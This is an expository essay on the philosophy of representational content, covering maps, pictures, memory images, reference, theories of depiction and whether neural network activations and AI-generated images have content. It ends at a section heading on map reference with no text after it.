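# Content in Maps, Pictures, Memory Images and Neural Network Activations

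## What it means for a map, picture or memory to have content

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is a thing that stands for something else or is about it. Sentences are the most familiar example. A street map, a portrait and a memory of a childhood kitchen are also about particular places or people, and like sentences, they can be accurate or inaccurate. A representation's content is the way it presents things as being. Philosophers developed most of the theory of content for language, and they still disagree about how much of it applies to maps, pictures and memory images. The disagreement now extends to artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, because researchers routinely describe the networks' internal states as representations.

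### One city in four formats

In Toledo, Spain, the cathedral stands west of the Alcázar, a fortress-palace on higher ground. A guidebook writer can state this fact in a sentence. A mapmaker can show it on a sketch map with north at the top by drawing a cross for the cathedral to the left of a square for the Alcázar. A painter looking at the city from the north would put the cathedral on the right, because west is to the right of anyone facing south. A visitor who once stood where the painter did may later picture the view, with the cathedral's spire on the right and the Alcázar on the left.

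The vehicle is the physical thing that represents something. Here the vehicles are printed letters, ink on paper, pigment on canvas and, for the visitor, some state of the brain. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that the word is useful for talking about such a thing without deciding what, if anything, it represents.

Vehicle and content can vary separately. A Spanish translation of the guidebook sentence has different letters but the same content. One vehicle can also carry different contents under different conventions. El Greco's *View and Plan of Toledo*, from about 1608, includes a street plan of the city with south at the top and west to the right. A reader who assumed that north was at the top would read the same marks as placing every building on the wrong side of its neighbours.

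Some writers use "content" for the thing in the world that a representation is about. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for AI researchers, uses the word this way, calling the lines on a map the vehicle and the territory the content. This usage distinguishes what is inside a system from what is outside it, but it doesn't work for a map with a mistake in it. The mistake is in how the map presents the territory, not in the territory itself, so discussing error requires a word for how the map presents it.

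Content in this sense can be singular or attributive. The guidebook sentence's singular content is the two particular buildings it is about, and its attributive content is the relation it ascribes to them, being west of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) illustrates the difference with two portraits of Leo Tolstoy. Kramskoy's, from 1873, shows a dark-haired man seated in a black smock, and Repin's, from 1901, shows a grey-haired man standing in a white one. The portraits have the same singular content but different attributive content. Conversely, if a film set copied Toledo stone by stone, a photograph of the set could match a photograph of the city patch for patch and still be of different buildings.

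A representation's accuracy depends partly on its target, the situation we check it against, which neither side of its content determines. A plan of Toledo in 1608 does not become inaccurate when the city later acquires a railway station, because its target is the city in 1608. Similarly, the target of the visitor's memory is the view on the afternoon of the visit, so later building does not make the memory inaccurate. The distinction between the target and both sides of content comes from work on how pictures can be accurate, but it also applies to the other cases.

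All four representations of Toledo can be wrong. If the guidebook prints "east" for "west", the sentence is false. If the map-maker swaps the cross and the square, the map misplaces two buildings. The visitor may remember the spire on the wrong side of the palace. El Greco's other *View of Toledo*, now in New York, actually does misplace a building. It shows only the eastern part of the city, seen from the north. The cathedral would be outside that view, but El Greco moved it in and put it on the wrong side of the Alcázar, to the left.

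This may not be an error. The Met's catalogue entry for *View of Toledo* describes the painting as "an emotive rather than a documentary vision". If El Greco never meant it to match the skyline, its content doesn't fit the city, but it isn't a misrepresentation, because the actual skyline was not its target. In the *View and Plan*, he put a hospital on a cloud and explained in an inscription on the canvas that in its proper place it would have hidden the city gate. Someone who knew only the paint and the city could list the mismatches in either picture, but would also need to know what the picture was for to say which of them were mistakes.

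The guidebook, the map, the painting and the memory differ in format, the way a system builds its vehicles and combines them to carry content. Two maps can share a format even if one is ink and the other pixels, and a sentence and a map can carry the same information in different formats. Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, looks for format in how the marks function within a system: how users get at the information, what other representations the system can produce, and how a change in one part affects the whole. Moving the cross on the sketch map changes its distance and direction from every other mark, whereas changing a word in one guidebook sentence leaves the sentences around it as they were.

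### Why philosophers took sentences as the model

Greenberg observes in *Beyond Resemblance* that the formal analysis of language drove the study of representation for most of the twentieth century, first in logic and then in computing and cognitive science. Language suited this role because a sentence has parts, each part contributes to its meaning, and there is an exact account of how those contributions combine.

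The account goes back to Gottlob Frege, the German logician. "The cathedral" and "the Alcázar" name things. "Stands west of" is a predicate, an expression with gaps that names can fill. Frege treated what a predicate stands for as a function, which takes objects as input and gives a truth value as output:

West(cathedral, Alcázar) = True

West(Alcázar, cathedral) = False

Predication is putting names into the gaps of a predicate to make a sentence that is true or false. Two names in a row make only a list, which is neither true nor false, so a predicate is needed to connect them. The resulting sentences can then be used to build larger ones, with forms such as "It is not the case that…" and "Either… or…", so a small vocabulary can produce unlimited sentences.

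A proposition is, roughly, what a declarative sentence expresses and what a person who accepts the sentence believes. An English sentence and its Spanish translation express the same proposition. Camp distinguishes two accounts of what propositions are, and how interesting it is to ask whether a map has propositional content depends on which account is used.

On one account, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, that is, of complete ways things could have been. The guidebook sentence expresses the set

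{w : the cathedral is west of the Alcázar in w}

and it is true if the actual world is in the set. "The Alcázar stands east of the cathedral" picks out exactly the same worlds and so expresses the same proposition. The other account gives propositions an inner structure that mirrors the parts of the sentence. In the version that descends from Bertrand Russell, the guidebook sentence expresses ⟨west of, cathedral, Alcázar⟩ and its converse expresses ⟨east of, Alcázar, cathedral⟩, and these are different propositions. On the sketch map there is nothing to correspond to the difference. A single arrangement of cross and square does for both.

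If propositions are sets of worlds, maps and pictures have propositional content almost automatically, since each fits some ways the world could be and rules out others. One could even write out a picture as a very long sentence giving the colour of every pixel. Camp accepts this but objects that it makes the answer too easy. People would still read maps and sentences differently, reason with them differently and make different mistakes with them, and these differences would become questions about form. Whether maps and pictures have propositional content is a substantive question only if "propositional" means a particular kind of structure, with predication as its standard example.

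The sentence model also spread from public language to the mind. Rescorla (2019), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, traces the idea that thinking takes place in a mental language, Mentalese, from medieval philosophy to its revival by Jerry Fodor in 1975. On this view, a person who believes that whales are mammals stands in a psychological relation to a mental sentence with that meaning. Reasoning also uses mental sentences, as when a person moves from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to "Moby Dick is a mammal". The view is attractive because the structure of the sentences can explain why the reasoning works. Philosophers of mind accordingly focused mostly on states such as belief and desire, which take a whole proposition as their object. Grzankowski (2013), in *Non-Propositional Attitudes*, discusses states that this focus leaves out, such as Antony's love for Cleopatra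 and Indiana Jones's fear of snakes, neither of which is obviously an attitude to a proposition.

Maps, pictures and memory images may have content, as sentences do, or they may only prompt people to form thoughts in words. If they do have content, it may be the same kind that sentences have or a different kind.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of content maps and pictures have. Gregory, in *Pictures, Propositions, and Predicates*, holds that a picture's characteristic content is like that of a predicate. It characterises things as looking a certain way from a viewpoint, but is not a complete claim. Grzankowski holds that pictures have propositional content just as sentences do, and that the difference lies in the vehicles that carry it. Camp denies that maps have propositional structure. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, discuss cognitive maps, the internal states with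 which mammals keep track of landmarks and their own position. They argue that these states are non-conceptual, meaning that an animal can be in one without having the concepts someone would need to describe it.

Part of this disagreement seems verbal, since anyone who takes propositions to be sets of worlds can accept both Grzankowski's view of pictures and Camp's view of map structure. The disagreement about accuracy is real. Tim Crane has argued that pictures can be accurate but never true, because a sentence is either true or false, while a map with one of its fifty churches in the wrong place is mostly right. Camp thinks there is a difference here, but a less sharp one than Crane claims. People do call maps true or false, and they judge a long book by how accurate it is, even though it consists of sentences.

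### How a name gets its bearer

Singular content needs a separate explanation of what makes a name, a patch of paint or a memory about one individual and not about another just like it. Philosophers have developed such explanations most fully for names, for which there are two standard accounts.

On the descriptive account, which derives from Frege and Russell, a speaker associates a description with the name, and the bearer is whoever fits it. On the causal account, which Saul Kripke made famous in *Naming and Necessity*, somebody first gives the name to a person or place, and the name then passes down a chain of speakers who each intend to use it for the same thing. The bearer is the person or place first given the name, even if the speaker knows nothing true about it.

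The descriptive and causal accounts usually agree about whom a name refers to, but they disagree when the description fits the wrong person. Suppose that the only thing a museum visitor believes about El Greco is that he painted the *View and Plan of Toledo*. Most scholars accept the attribution, but Guillermo Santacruz Sánchez de Rojas has argued that El Greco's son, Jorge Manuel, painted the entire picture. If he is right, only the son fits the visitor's description. On the descriptive account, the visitor's "El Greco" then refers to Jorge Manuel, and the remark "El Greco painted this" is true. On the causal account, the name traces back through guidebooks, scholars and neighbours to the father, and the remark is false. Kripke imagined a similar case in which someone else had secretly proved a theorem credited to the logician Kurt Gödel. Most philosophers agreed with the causal account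 that the speaker has a false belief about Gödel rather than a true one about a stranger.

The causal account has trouble too. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named a part of the African mainland, and that Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. The name now refers to the island, even though its causal chain leads back to the mainland. Names such as "Pegasus" have no bearer for a chain to lead back to. Many philosophers therefore combine the accounts, holding that reference depends mostly on causal history and partly on speakers' intentions or descriptions.

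The contrast between fit and causal history does not depend on words. Segovia, like Toledo, has a cathedral and an Alcázar, with the Alcázar to the west. Suppose the visitor to Toledo now remembers the spire on the left and the palace on the right, as they would appear from the north in Segovia. If fit alone decides what the image is of, it is an accurate image of Segovia, where the visitor may never have been, whereas if causal history decides, it is an image of Toledo with the buildings reversed. An account based on fit alone therefore makes some errors hard to commit, because a bad enough memory of one thing counts as a memory of something else.

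### Content that needs an interpreter

A tree stump has about one ring for each year the tree lived, so a forester can count the rings to find the tree's age. Martínez remarks that it is still awkward to call the rings a representation, because nothing in the tree reads them. The ink on a map likewise forms a pattern whatever anyone thinks, but it is about Toledo only because people made it and use it as a map of Toledo. Content that something has only because its makers or users interpret it is called derived content.

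Not all content can be derived from other content. If the map gets its content from its readers' thoughts, those thoughts must get their content from something too, and appealing to further readers would raise the same question about their thoughts. The visitor's memory of Toledo seems to be about Toledo even though nobody interprets the visitor's brain. Most philosophical theories of what gives such inner states their content appeal to the states' causal links with the world, their functions, or both.

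In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what programmers and users read into them. He illustrated the problem with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The entries explain characters only with other characters, so the learner cannot connect any of them to things in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same question about current AI systems, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They note that the question does not arise for a photocopier, because a copied page keeps the meaning its author gave it. A language model, however, composes sentences that nobody has written before, so their meaning cannot simply be credited to an author.

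Coelho Mollo and Millière call meaning "intrinsic" if it does not depend on somebody else's reading of a system's states. The term can mislead, because intrinsic meaning in this sense may still depend heavily on the system's surroundings and past, for instance on a causal link between its states and actual trees. They also distinguish whether a system's states have content from whether the system understands anything or has a mind.

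Most people learn what a representation is from maps and other public signs. In *Intro to the Symposium*, their guide to a journal issue on representation in neuroscience and AI, Sprevak and Fallon (2026) warn that many difficulties arise when people apply assumptions about such signs to brains and machines. The papers they summarise show some of these difficulties.

Anyone can point to a paper map's vehicle, the physical thing that carries its content, but it is not obvious what the vehicle is in a neural network. Fintan Mallory argues that no single kind of component is the vehicle and that no single format covers every case. A map also has a separate reader who already has thoughts, whereas a brain has only further processes that respond to a given state. John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that neuroscientists should look at how those processes use a state before calling it a representation,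 and that many supposed representations may be only links in a causal chain. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science, including in whether a representation can be wrong.

A map-maker chooses symbols for things that people already care about, such as churches, roads and rivers, whereas a network develops its categories in training without anyone choosing them. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states match human concepts poorly or not at all. If so, a researcher who asks which activation stands for "cathedral" may be looking for one that doesn't exist.

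### The basic parts of a neural network

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps, its layers. In the simplest design, a layer takes the list x from the layer before it and computes

h = f(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of numbers called weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result h is the layer's activation for that input. If h contains a thousand numbers, one can treat it as a point, or vector, in a thousand-dimensional space. Training gradually adjusts W and b until the network's outputs are good. After training, the weights stay fixed and the activations vary with the input.

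A language model is a network whose basic task is to predict text. It splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each. Its layers transform these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens, and the last step gives a probability for every possible next token. In training, the program compares this prediction with the token that came next and changes the weights to make that token more likely. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors. Developers usually train the model further to give helpful and accurate answers.

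Activations are the usual candidates for vehicles in a network. A vehicle might be the activity of a single unit (one number in the list), a direction in the space of activations, or a region of that space. Researchers often talk of "features" instead, and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that they use the word for both vehicles and content. Chris Olah and colleagues, in their 2020 work on image classifiers, use it mostly for parts of the network, such as curve detectors, while Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) use it mostly for what the network detects, such as a dog's snout. Finding the vehicle (which units or directions carry the representation) may require different experiments from finding the content (whether the model represents dogs, for example, or anything fluffy).

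One of the two tools that recur in those experiments is the probe, a small model that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the names of a thousand Spanish towns, records the activation h for each at one layer, and looks for weights w and a number c such that w·h + c is close to the town's latitude. If the formula also works for towns not used to fit it, the activations carry information about latitude in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. But perhaps nothing in the network uses that information, just as a forester can count a tree's rings to learn its age although nothing in the tree uses them that way.

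An intervention tests whether later layers of the model use the information a probe has found. The researcher changes the activation, for example by adding a multiple of w to it, then runs the remaining layers and looks at the output. If the model now answers questions about Toledo as though the city lay further north, later layers were using the direction w for something to do with latitude. If the answers don't change, the model may carry the information without using it, or it may use the information in a form that this change did not affect.

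## How a picture shows a scene and the particular things in it

A natural first answer to how pictures show things is that they look like them. Nelson Goodman attacked that answer in *Languages of Art* (1968), and later theories of pictures often start from his attack. The claim he criticised was that

A depicts B if and only if A appreciably resembles B.

Resemblance is not enough to make one thing a picture of another. Everything resembles itself perfectly, but a chair is not a picture of itself. Resemblance also runs both ways. If Goya's portrait resembles the Duke of Wellington, then the Duke resembles the portrait equally, but he is not a picture of it. A good copy of the portrait looks much more like the original canvas than like the Duke, yet it depicts the Duke. Goodman also pointed out that a girl is not a representation of her twin sister.

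These examples refute the formula, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that none of the philosophers Goodman was criticising had proposed it. They show that resemblance doesn't turn a thing into a representation, but it might still be what makes some representations pictures and others descriptions. The encyclopedia compares this role to that of simultaneity in the word "now", which refers to the time when someone uses it. Simultaneity is symmetric, as resemblance is, but it still explains which time the word refers to.

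A harder problem is to say in what respect a picture resembles its subject, since a flat canvas can depict a city, which is not flat. Descartes noticed in 1637 that, because of foreshortening, an oval in a picture often represents a circle better than another circle does. Goodman added that a thing has no single look for an artist to copy, since the same object is "a man, a swarm of atoms, a complex of cells, a fiddler" and more.

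Goodman concluded that pictures stand for things by convention, as names do, and that a system of symbols is pictorial because of its structure. For instance, between any two pictures there is a third that differs slightly from both. *Depictive Structure?* gives counterexamples. Chess diagrams are pictures of a sort, but there are only finitely many of them, while the positions of a clock's hands shade into one another without being pictures of the time. If pictures work by convention, it is also puzzling that people learn to read them so quickly. Flint Schier and Richard Wollheim observed that someone who can recognise a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can recognise a picture of a dog, whereas someone who has learned that "chat" is French for cat cannot work out what "chien" means. Some conventional systems, such as guitar tablature, are equally easy to extend to new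 cases, but they have a general rule that a learner can pick up from a few examples. Projection may supply such a rule for pictures.

### Projecting a scene onto a surface

If a painter looks at Toledo through a window with one eye closed and, without moving, traces the outline of everything in view on the glass, the tracing is a projection of the city. Straight lines run from every visible point of the scene to a single point, the viewpoint, and each line leaves a mark where it crosses a flat surface, the picture plane. A further rule determines what mark each line leaves. In a simple line drawing, lines from edges leave black points and lines from surfaces leave white ones.

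Renaissance artists used projection as a recipe for making pictures. Several philosophers have since turned it into a condition on what a finished picture can show. Greenberg (2021), in *Semantics of Pictorial Space*, calls his version the Projection Principle. A scene, for him, is a pair ⟨w, v⟩, where w is a possible world and v is a viewpoint in it, with a position, an orientation and a time. A picture P, read in a system of depiction S, can have a certain content only if P is a projection of every scene that fits the content:

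content of P in S ⊆ {⟨w, v⟩ : proj_S(w, v) = P}

The condition is purely geometrical, so it does not depend on how the picture was made or what viewers experience when they look at it. It still rules out many scenes. In Greenberg's example, an 1860 engraving of Timbuktu cannot show an empty room or a herd of elk under this condition.

But many different scenes pass the test. Let the picture plane stand 1 m in front of the viewpoint. By similar triangles, an upright post of height H at a distance D leaves a mark of height

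h = H × (1 m / D)

A 2 m post at 4 m leaves a mark 0.5 m high, and so does a 3 m post at 6 m or a 50 m tower at 100 m. If the viewpoint is level with their bases, the marks also fall in the same place, so the pictures are identical.

Even when the picture includes the ground, a viewer can tell the posts apart only by assuming that the ground is flat. With the viewpoint 1.5 m above flat ground, the nearer post's mark runs from 37.5 cm below eye level to 12.5 cm above it, and the farther post's from 25 cm below to 25 cm above, so the pictures differ. But if the ground falls away so that the farther post stands 75 cm lower, its mark coincides with the nearer post's again.

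Projection therefore fixes the direction of every visible edge and surface from the viewpoint, but not its distance, and so not its size or solid shape. John Kulvicki, following John Haugeland, calls what projection fixes "bare bones" or "skeletal" content. Greenberg once held that any projection of a scene is an accurate picture of it, which would make skeletal content the whole of a picture's content. He gave this up because countless lopsided solids project to the same lines as a cube, so on that view a drawing of a cube wouldn't show anything as a cube.

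### What viewers and systems of depiction add

According to Kulvicki, viewers supply much of what is missing by recognising things. A pattern of edges triggers the same ability to recognise cubes, people or horses that the real things do. This explains why people see a cube in the drawing and not one of the lopsided solids, which they have never learned to recognise.

Some cases remain unsettled. Greenberg, in *Seven Puzzles of Pictorial Content*, imagines an artist who looks through a peephole into an Ames room, a room with slanting walls and floor that looks rectangular from exactly that spot. The artist doesn't know this and draws what is visible without making a mistake. If recognition determines the shape, the drawing shows a rectangular room, so it is inaccurate even though the artist made no mistake. If the real room determines the shape, the drawing shows slanting walls that nobody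 would see in it. Kulvicki replied that people might well see such drawings as showing Ames rooms if Ames rooms were as common as ordinary ones. That is plausible, but it makes the drawing's content depend on what kinds of room its viewers are used to.

Another puzzle concerns a cube and a long box, each drawn from directly in front of a square face, so that both drawings are the same plain square. Viewers cannot get from a square to a cube by recognition alone, so a viewer who says that one drawing shows a cube must be using outside knowledge of how the artist made it. Greenberg doubts that such outside knowledge can count without limit toward what a picture depicts. A portrait of Lady Gaga does not depict her as having sung "Telephone", even if viewers know that she did.

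A system of depiction determines which kind of projection a picture uses. Engineers often use parallel projection, in which the lines run at right angles to the picture plane instead of meeting at a point. In such a drawing, the 2 m post and the 3 m post are drawn with marks of different lengths, however far away the posts are. A reader who knows the system can measure the posts' heights from the drawing, but not their distances.

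The system also determines which features of the marks to ascribe to the subject. Viewers of a black-and-white photograph don't conclude that the people in it are grey. Terrone points out in *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction* that a single picture can have its own rules about this. In *The Green Stripe*, Matisse's portrait of his wife, a green band runs down the middle of her face, and a viewer who took it for a birthmark would misunderstand the painting.

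Greenberg limits his principle to broadly realistic pictures and treats caricature and stylised drawing separately. This limit may be unavoidable, since *Projection, Recognition, and Pictorial Diversity* argues that neither projection nor recognition, nor any single combination of the two, accounts for all pictures.

### Whether pictures have a grammar

Kulvicki has tried to describe the skeletal layer with something like a grammar, in which the parts of a picture make fixed contributions that together give the content of the whole. He proposes that a colour photograph has two kinds of parts, positions and colours. Each position on its surface stands for a place in a flat array, which is the scene as it projects towards the viewpoint. The colour at that position ascribes a property to that place. The property is the colour of the light that reaches the viewpoint rather than the colour of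 a surface, because a pink wall in white light and a white wall in pink light look the same in a photograph.

Hopkins (2023), in *Design & Syntax in Pictures*, tests the proposal on black-and-white images, where only the amount of light matters. How much light reaches the eye from a surface (its luminance) depends on how much falls on it (illuminance) and on the share it reflects (reflectance):

luminance = illuminance × reflectance

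The test case is the checkershadow illusion, an image by the vision scientist Edward Adelson that shows a checkerboard partly in shadow. Square A is a dark square in the light and square B is a pale square in the shadow. On the page, both patches are the same grey, though almost nobody believes it at first. Such a match could also arise on a real board. For example, if A reflected 20 per cent of 100 units of light and B reflected 50 per cent of 40 units, each would send 20 units to the eye.

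If a given shade of grey always made the same contribution, the image would depict A and B as sending equal amounts of light to the viewpoint. But viewers do not see the squares that way. A second version of the image joins the two patches with bars of the same grey, making it obvious that they match on the page. Hopkins reports that even then he cannot see the depicted squares as equally bright, and that when he tries, the bars start to look paler around B. He adds the principle that a picture depicts only what suitable viewers can see in it. The image therefore does not depict A and B as matching, so the same grey makes different contributions in different places.

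Hopkins considers several replies Kulvicki could make. One is that the relevant part of the picture might be the grey a patch appears to have, which does differ between A and B. However, the patches seem to look different partly because the viewer already sees a shadow in the picture, so the viewer would need to know what the whole picture means to identify its parts. Another reply is that viewers unconsciously register that the patches match. A third is that painters with enough training can see the match. If only they can, it is unclear how everyone else recognises the checkerboard, since Kulvicki holds that people recognise depicted scenes through the skeletal layer.

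Hopkins suggests that we give up the idea of a pictorial grammar and speak of a picture's "design", meaning the visible features of the surface that make viewers respond as they do. The same feature may lead people to see leaves in one corner and shade in another.

The objection is strongest against theories like Kulvicki's, which explain the rest of a picture's content by viewers' sensitivity to the basic layer. Greenberg makes content independent of viewers' perception and argues that the two regularly differ. He could accept that the image depicts the squares as equally bright and that viewers misperceive this. But pictures would then have contents that their users never consciously notice, which Hopkins finds extravagant for symbols that people make to communicate.

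### The cube that was not on the desk

Projection, recognition and systems of depiction all concern how a picture presents things, but they don't settle which particular things it presents. A drawing of one cube is equally a projection of any matching cube in the same position, and it triggers the same recognition whichever cube it depicts.

Greenberg defines a picture as accurate if and only if the particular things it is of have, in its target scene, the properties it ascribes to them. He illustrates this with an early nineteenth-century French print that shows the Great Sphinx partly in front of a pyramid. The print's target is a part of Giza, seen from a certain spot at a certain time in the 1820s. If the artist, working from that spot, had drawn the Sphinx standing clear of the pyramid, the print would have been inaccurate, even if the Sphinx does look that way from somewhere else.

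An artist doesn't have to see a picture's target. The target of a police sketch is the scene the witness saw. The target of an architect's drawing of a planned extension is a set of possible scenes, because the client's instructions leave open details such as where the sun will be. Greenberg counts the drawing as accurate if it fits at least one scene in the set.

Greenberg uses the following case to argue that we need a separate list of the things a picture is of, because we can't work it out from the target and the properties the picture ascribes. In the garden, an artist sees a cube with a star painted on it and learns that its name is Cubey. The next day the artist sits down at an empty desk to draw what is there, hallucinates Cubey on the desk, and draws the desk with Cubey on it. Greenberg takes the drawing to be of Cubey and to be inaccurate.

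The target is the empty desk, because that is the scene the artist set out to draw. If the target were the imaginary scene the artist seemed to see, the drawing would wrongly count as accurate, because it matches that scene perfectly.

The simplest account of how the target determines the things depicted is that a picture is of whatever is visible from the target's viewpoint. This works for most drawings from life, including bad ones. A bad drawing of the Sphinx is still of the Sphinx, because the Sphinx was in front of the artist. But Cubey is not visible on the empty desk, so on this account the drawing would be only of the desk.

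Alternatively, a picture might be of whatever uniquely fits its description. This resembles the descriptive account of names. If the candidates include everything in the world at the time of drawing, other cubes with stars on them may fit just as well, though the drawing is of none of them. If they include only what is visible from the target's viewpoint, there is no cube to find. Cubey also does not fit the description, because the drawing shows a cube on a desk and Cubey is in the garden. Accepting a rough fit would let in Cubey, but also every other object that is roughly similar.

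So neither the drawing's target nor the properties it ascribes, alone or together, explain its connection to Cubey. Greenberg concludes that particular things are directly part of a picture's content, just as a named thing is directly part of a sentence's content on the view that names have no descriptive meaning.

Someone who accepts this might try to dispense with the target instead. Perhaps the drawing is of Cubey-as-it-was-in-the-garden, a slice of Cubey's history confined to that place and time, and is inaccurate because this slice was not on a desk. Greenberg answers with a variant in which Cubey was on the desk the first day. On the second day, the artist goes to a forest to draw the trees, but hallucinates the entire scene from the day before and draws that. The slice of Cubey from the first day has every property the drawing ascribes to it, so on this proposal the drawing should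 be accurate. But it is inaccurate as a drawing of the forest. An identical drawing made at the desk the day before would have been accurate, so the two drawings must differ in their targets.

The argument depends on the judgement that the drawing on the empty desk is of Cubey in particular. A critic could say that it merely shows a cube. In another version of the story, Greenberg has the artist hallucinate a cube he has never seen. We would naturally say that this drawing shows a cube on the desk, but it shows no particular cube. The two drawings could match line for line, and the desk is empty in both cases. If only one of them is of Cubey, the difference must come from the artist's thoughts or from the earlier meeting in the garden.

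### What fixes the subject

On one account, the maker's intention determines what a picture depicts. Wittgenstein thought this was the obvious and correct answer to what makes a portrait a portrait of someone. Wollheim added a condition about viewers, holding that a surface depicts a thing if and only if viewers can see the thing in it and its maker intended them to. He admitted that after watching too many old films he might see the actor Charles Laughton in Holbein's portrait of Henry VIII. Terrone explains that seeing Laughton there is a mistake by the standard that the picture's history provides.

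Causal accounts instead explain what a picture is of by where it came from. *Quantifying In* (Kaplan 1968), an article mainly about reports of belief, holds that a picture is of a person only if that person played a significant part in the causal chain that produced it. Whether it is a good likeness is a separate matter. On Dominic Lopes's related view, a picture carries information from a source, and a viewer has to identify that source correctly to understand the picture.

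Recognition might also explain what a picture shows. Schier held that a picture is of something if and only if it can trigger a viewer's ability to recognise that thing. Suppose Ana and Inés are identical twins and Ana sits for her portrait. The portrait triggers recognition of Inés just as readily in anyone who knows her, but it isn't a portrait of Inés. Recognition seems to explain how a picture shows a woman of a certain appearance better than it explains which woman the picture shows. Goodman's view has a similar problem, because if a portrait works like a description, it portrays everyone who fits that description.

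When Ana sits for her own portrait, the painter's intention and the causal source both pick out Ana. But suppose that Inés secretly takes her sister's place, and the painter, believing the sitter is Ana, means to portray Ana. Every detail of the face then comes from Inés. Lopes uses this kind of case to argue against accounts based on intention. Newall (2011), in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, replies that the painter also intends to depict someone with just these features, and so succeeds in depicting Ana as having features that are really another person's. With twins who differ by a scar, this seems a reasonable description of the mistake. However, the painter also intended to portray the woman in the chair, who was Inés. These intentions conflict, and an account based on intention needs a way to settle which one determines whom the picture depicts.

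A painter who hires a model to pose as a goddess creates the opposite difficulty, because the painting's causal source is sometimes not its subject. Newall's example is the Libyan Sibyl, a prophetess on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. Michelangelo's preparatory drawings show a male model. Some of the man's anatomy probably survives in the fresco, so the fresco carries information about him, but Newall thinks it absurd to say that it depicts him. By contrast, Rembrandt probably used his companion Hendrickje Stoffels as the model for *Bathsheba* and made her recognisable, presumably on purpose, so the painting depicts both Stoffels and the biblical Bathsheba.

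Several doctors have diagnosed Stoffels from a shadow on the left breast in the painting. They have proposed breast cancer, tuberculosis and an infection connected with breastfeeding. Newall objects that they are treating the painting as a photograph. Rembrandt could have painted the shadow from memory, from another picture or out of habit. Even if the shadow does record a tumour, he depicted only a shape, because he did not intend to show a disease.

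Intention matters much less for photographs. A stranger who walks into the frame appears in the photograph whether or not the photographer intended it, and a camera that goes off by accident still photographs whatever is in front of it. In earlier work, Hopkins suggested that the relevant intention is the camera designer's. Newall finds it incredible that children all over the world interpret snapshots correctly because of something Louis Daguerre had in mind. A photograph shows what was in front of the camera because it would have been different if something else had been there. If Inés was in front of the lens, the photograph is of Inés, even if the photographer thinks it is of Ana.

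Newall combines the two standards in a single rule, that a picture's subject depends on the information its method of production can reliably convey. Painting reliably conveys what the painter means to convey and little else, while photography reliably conveys what was in front of the lens. He accepts that people could have adopted other rules. A community could decide by majority vote what each painting depicts, for example, but its paintings would be less useful for communicating.

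The rule explains the Sibyl, the tumour and the stranger in the frame, while neither intention nor causal source alone explains all three. It fits staged photographs less well. A still of Laughton as the king in *The Private Life of Henry VIII* (1933) is a photograph of Laughton, but within the film it also shows Henry, who died centuries before photography was invented. Only what the film-makers meant the audience to see can explain why it shows Henry. Terrone notes that intentions can matter for photographs, and causal sources for handmade pictures. Greenberg also appeals to both. He thinks that what a picture is of depends largely on the artist's intentions, but that these pick out a particular thing through the picture's causal history. In the Cubey case, the artist means to draw Cubey and can do so because of the meeting in the garden.

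### Images generated from a name

An image generator is a neural network trained on many captioned pictures to produce new pictures from written prompts. If a user types in a person's name and the result looks like that person, it is unclear whether the image is of anyone. *can ai let me see karl marx* (2022), a blog post about an image that the generator Midjourney made from a prompt containing "Karl Marx", concludes that the image is not of anyone. According to the post, a photograph is of Marx and a painted portrait is about Marx, but the generated image "merely resembles Marx". On this view, the program has only a complex set of dispositions to produce something that looks right when given those words.

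But a painter can depict Marx with a brush that has no knowledge of him, and the user may likewise be the maker of the image. *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023) takes this view of deepfakes, which are images and videos that learning algorithms produce by altering existing footage or generating new footage. It argues that people who make deepfakes control the result about as much as someone who draws or paints, so a deepfake depicts a person only if its creator intends it to.

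Masotti (2026) argues in *Depiction and synthetic images* that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the requirement of intention. Cases that challenge the requirement are easy to construct. Suppose that a user who has never heard of Marx asks for a Victorian revolutionary with an enormous beard, and the generator produces Marx's unmistakable face, which it learned from photographs of him. Nobody intended a picture of Marx, so if the image is still a picture of him, that must be because of its causal source in those photographs.

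Causal source also fails to settle what a picture is of in other cases. Suppose a user gives an image generator the name of a private person whose photograph was never in the training data. The resulting face is influenced slightly by photographs of many thousands of strangers, but hardly anyone would call it a picture of all of them. The user meant it to be of the named person, but it looks nothing like her, so it also fails Wollheim's condition that viewers can see her in it. If the face happens to match some other living person, a friend of that person will recognise someone who had no part in producing the image.

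Newall's rule gives a more promising answer, although he wrote before such generators existed and set digitally manipulated photographs aside. Under his rule, whether a picture depicts a person depends on whether the method reliably conveys information about that person. A generator trained on many labelled photographs of Marx may reliably produce his features in response to his name, but it does not do this for an obscure person's name. The same generator would then depict some people and not others, and the rule would leave it unclear whether it depicts people with only a handful of photographs in the training data.

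Masotti considers a theory without intentions, a revised theory of intentions, and the view that synthetic images depict nothing, and he finds none of them satisfactory. Synthetic images also provide counterexamples to theories without intentions, and he doubts that any of the revised theories of intentions will work. The view that synthetic images depict nothing avoids the counterexamples, but it has implausible consequences, some of them ethical. If it is right, a woman who complains that a fabricated image shows her taking a bribe is mistaken, because the image doesn't depict her.

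## How the markers and locations on a map refer

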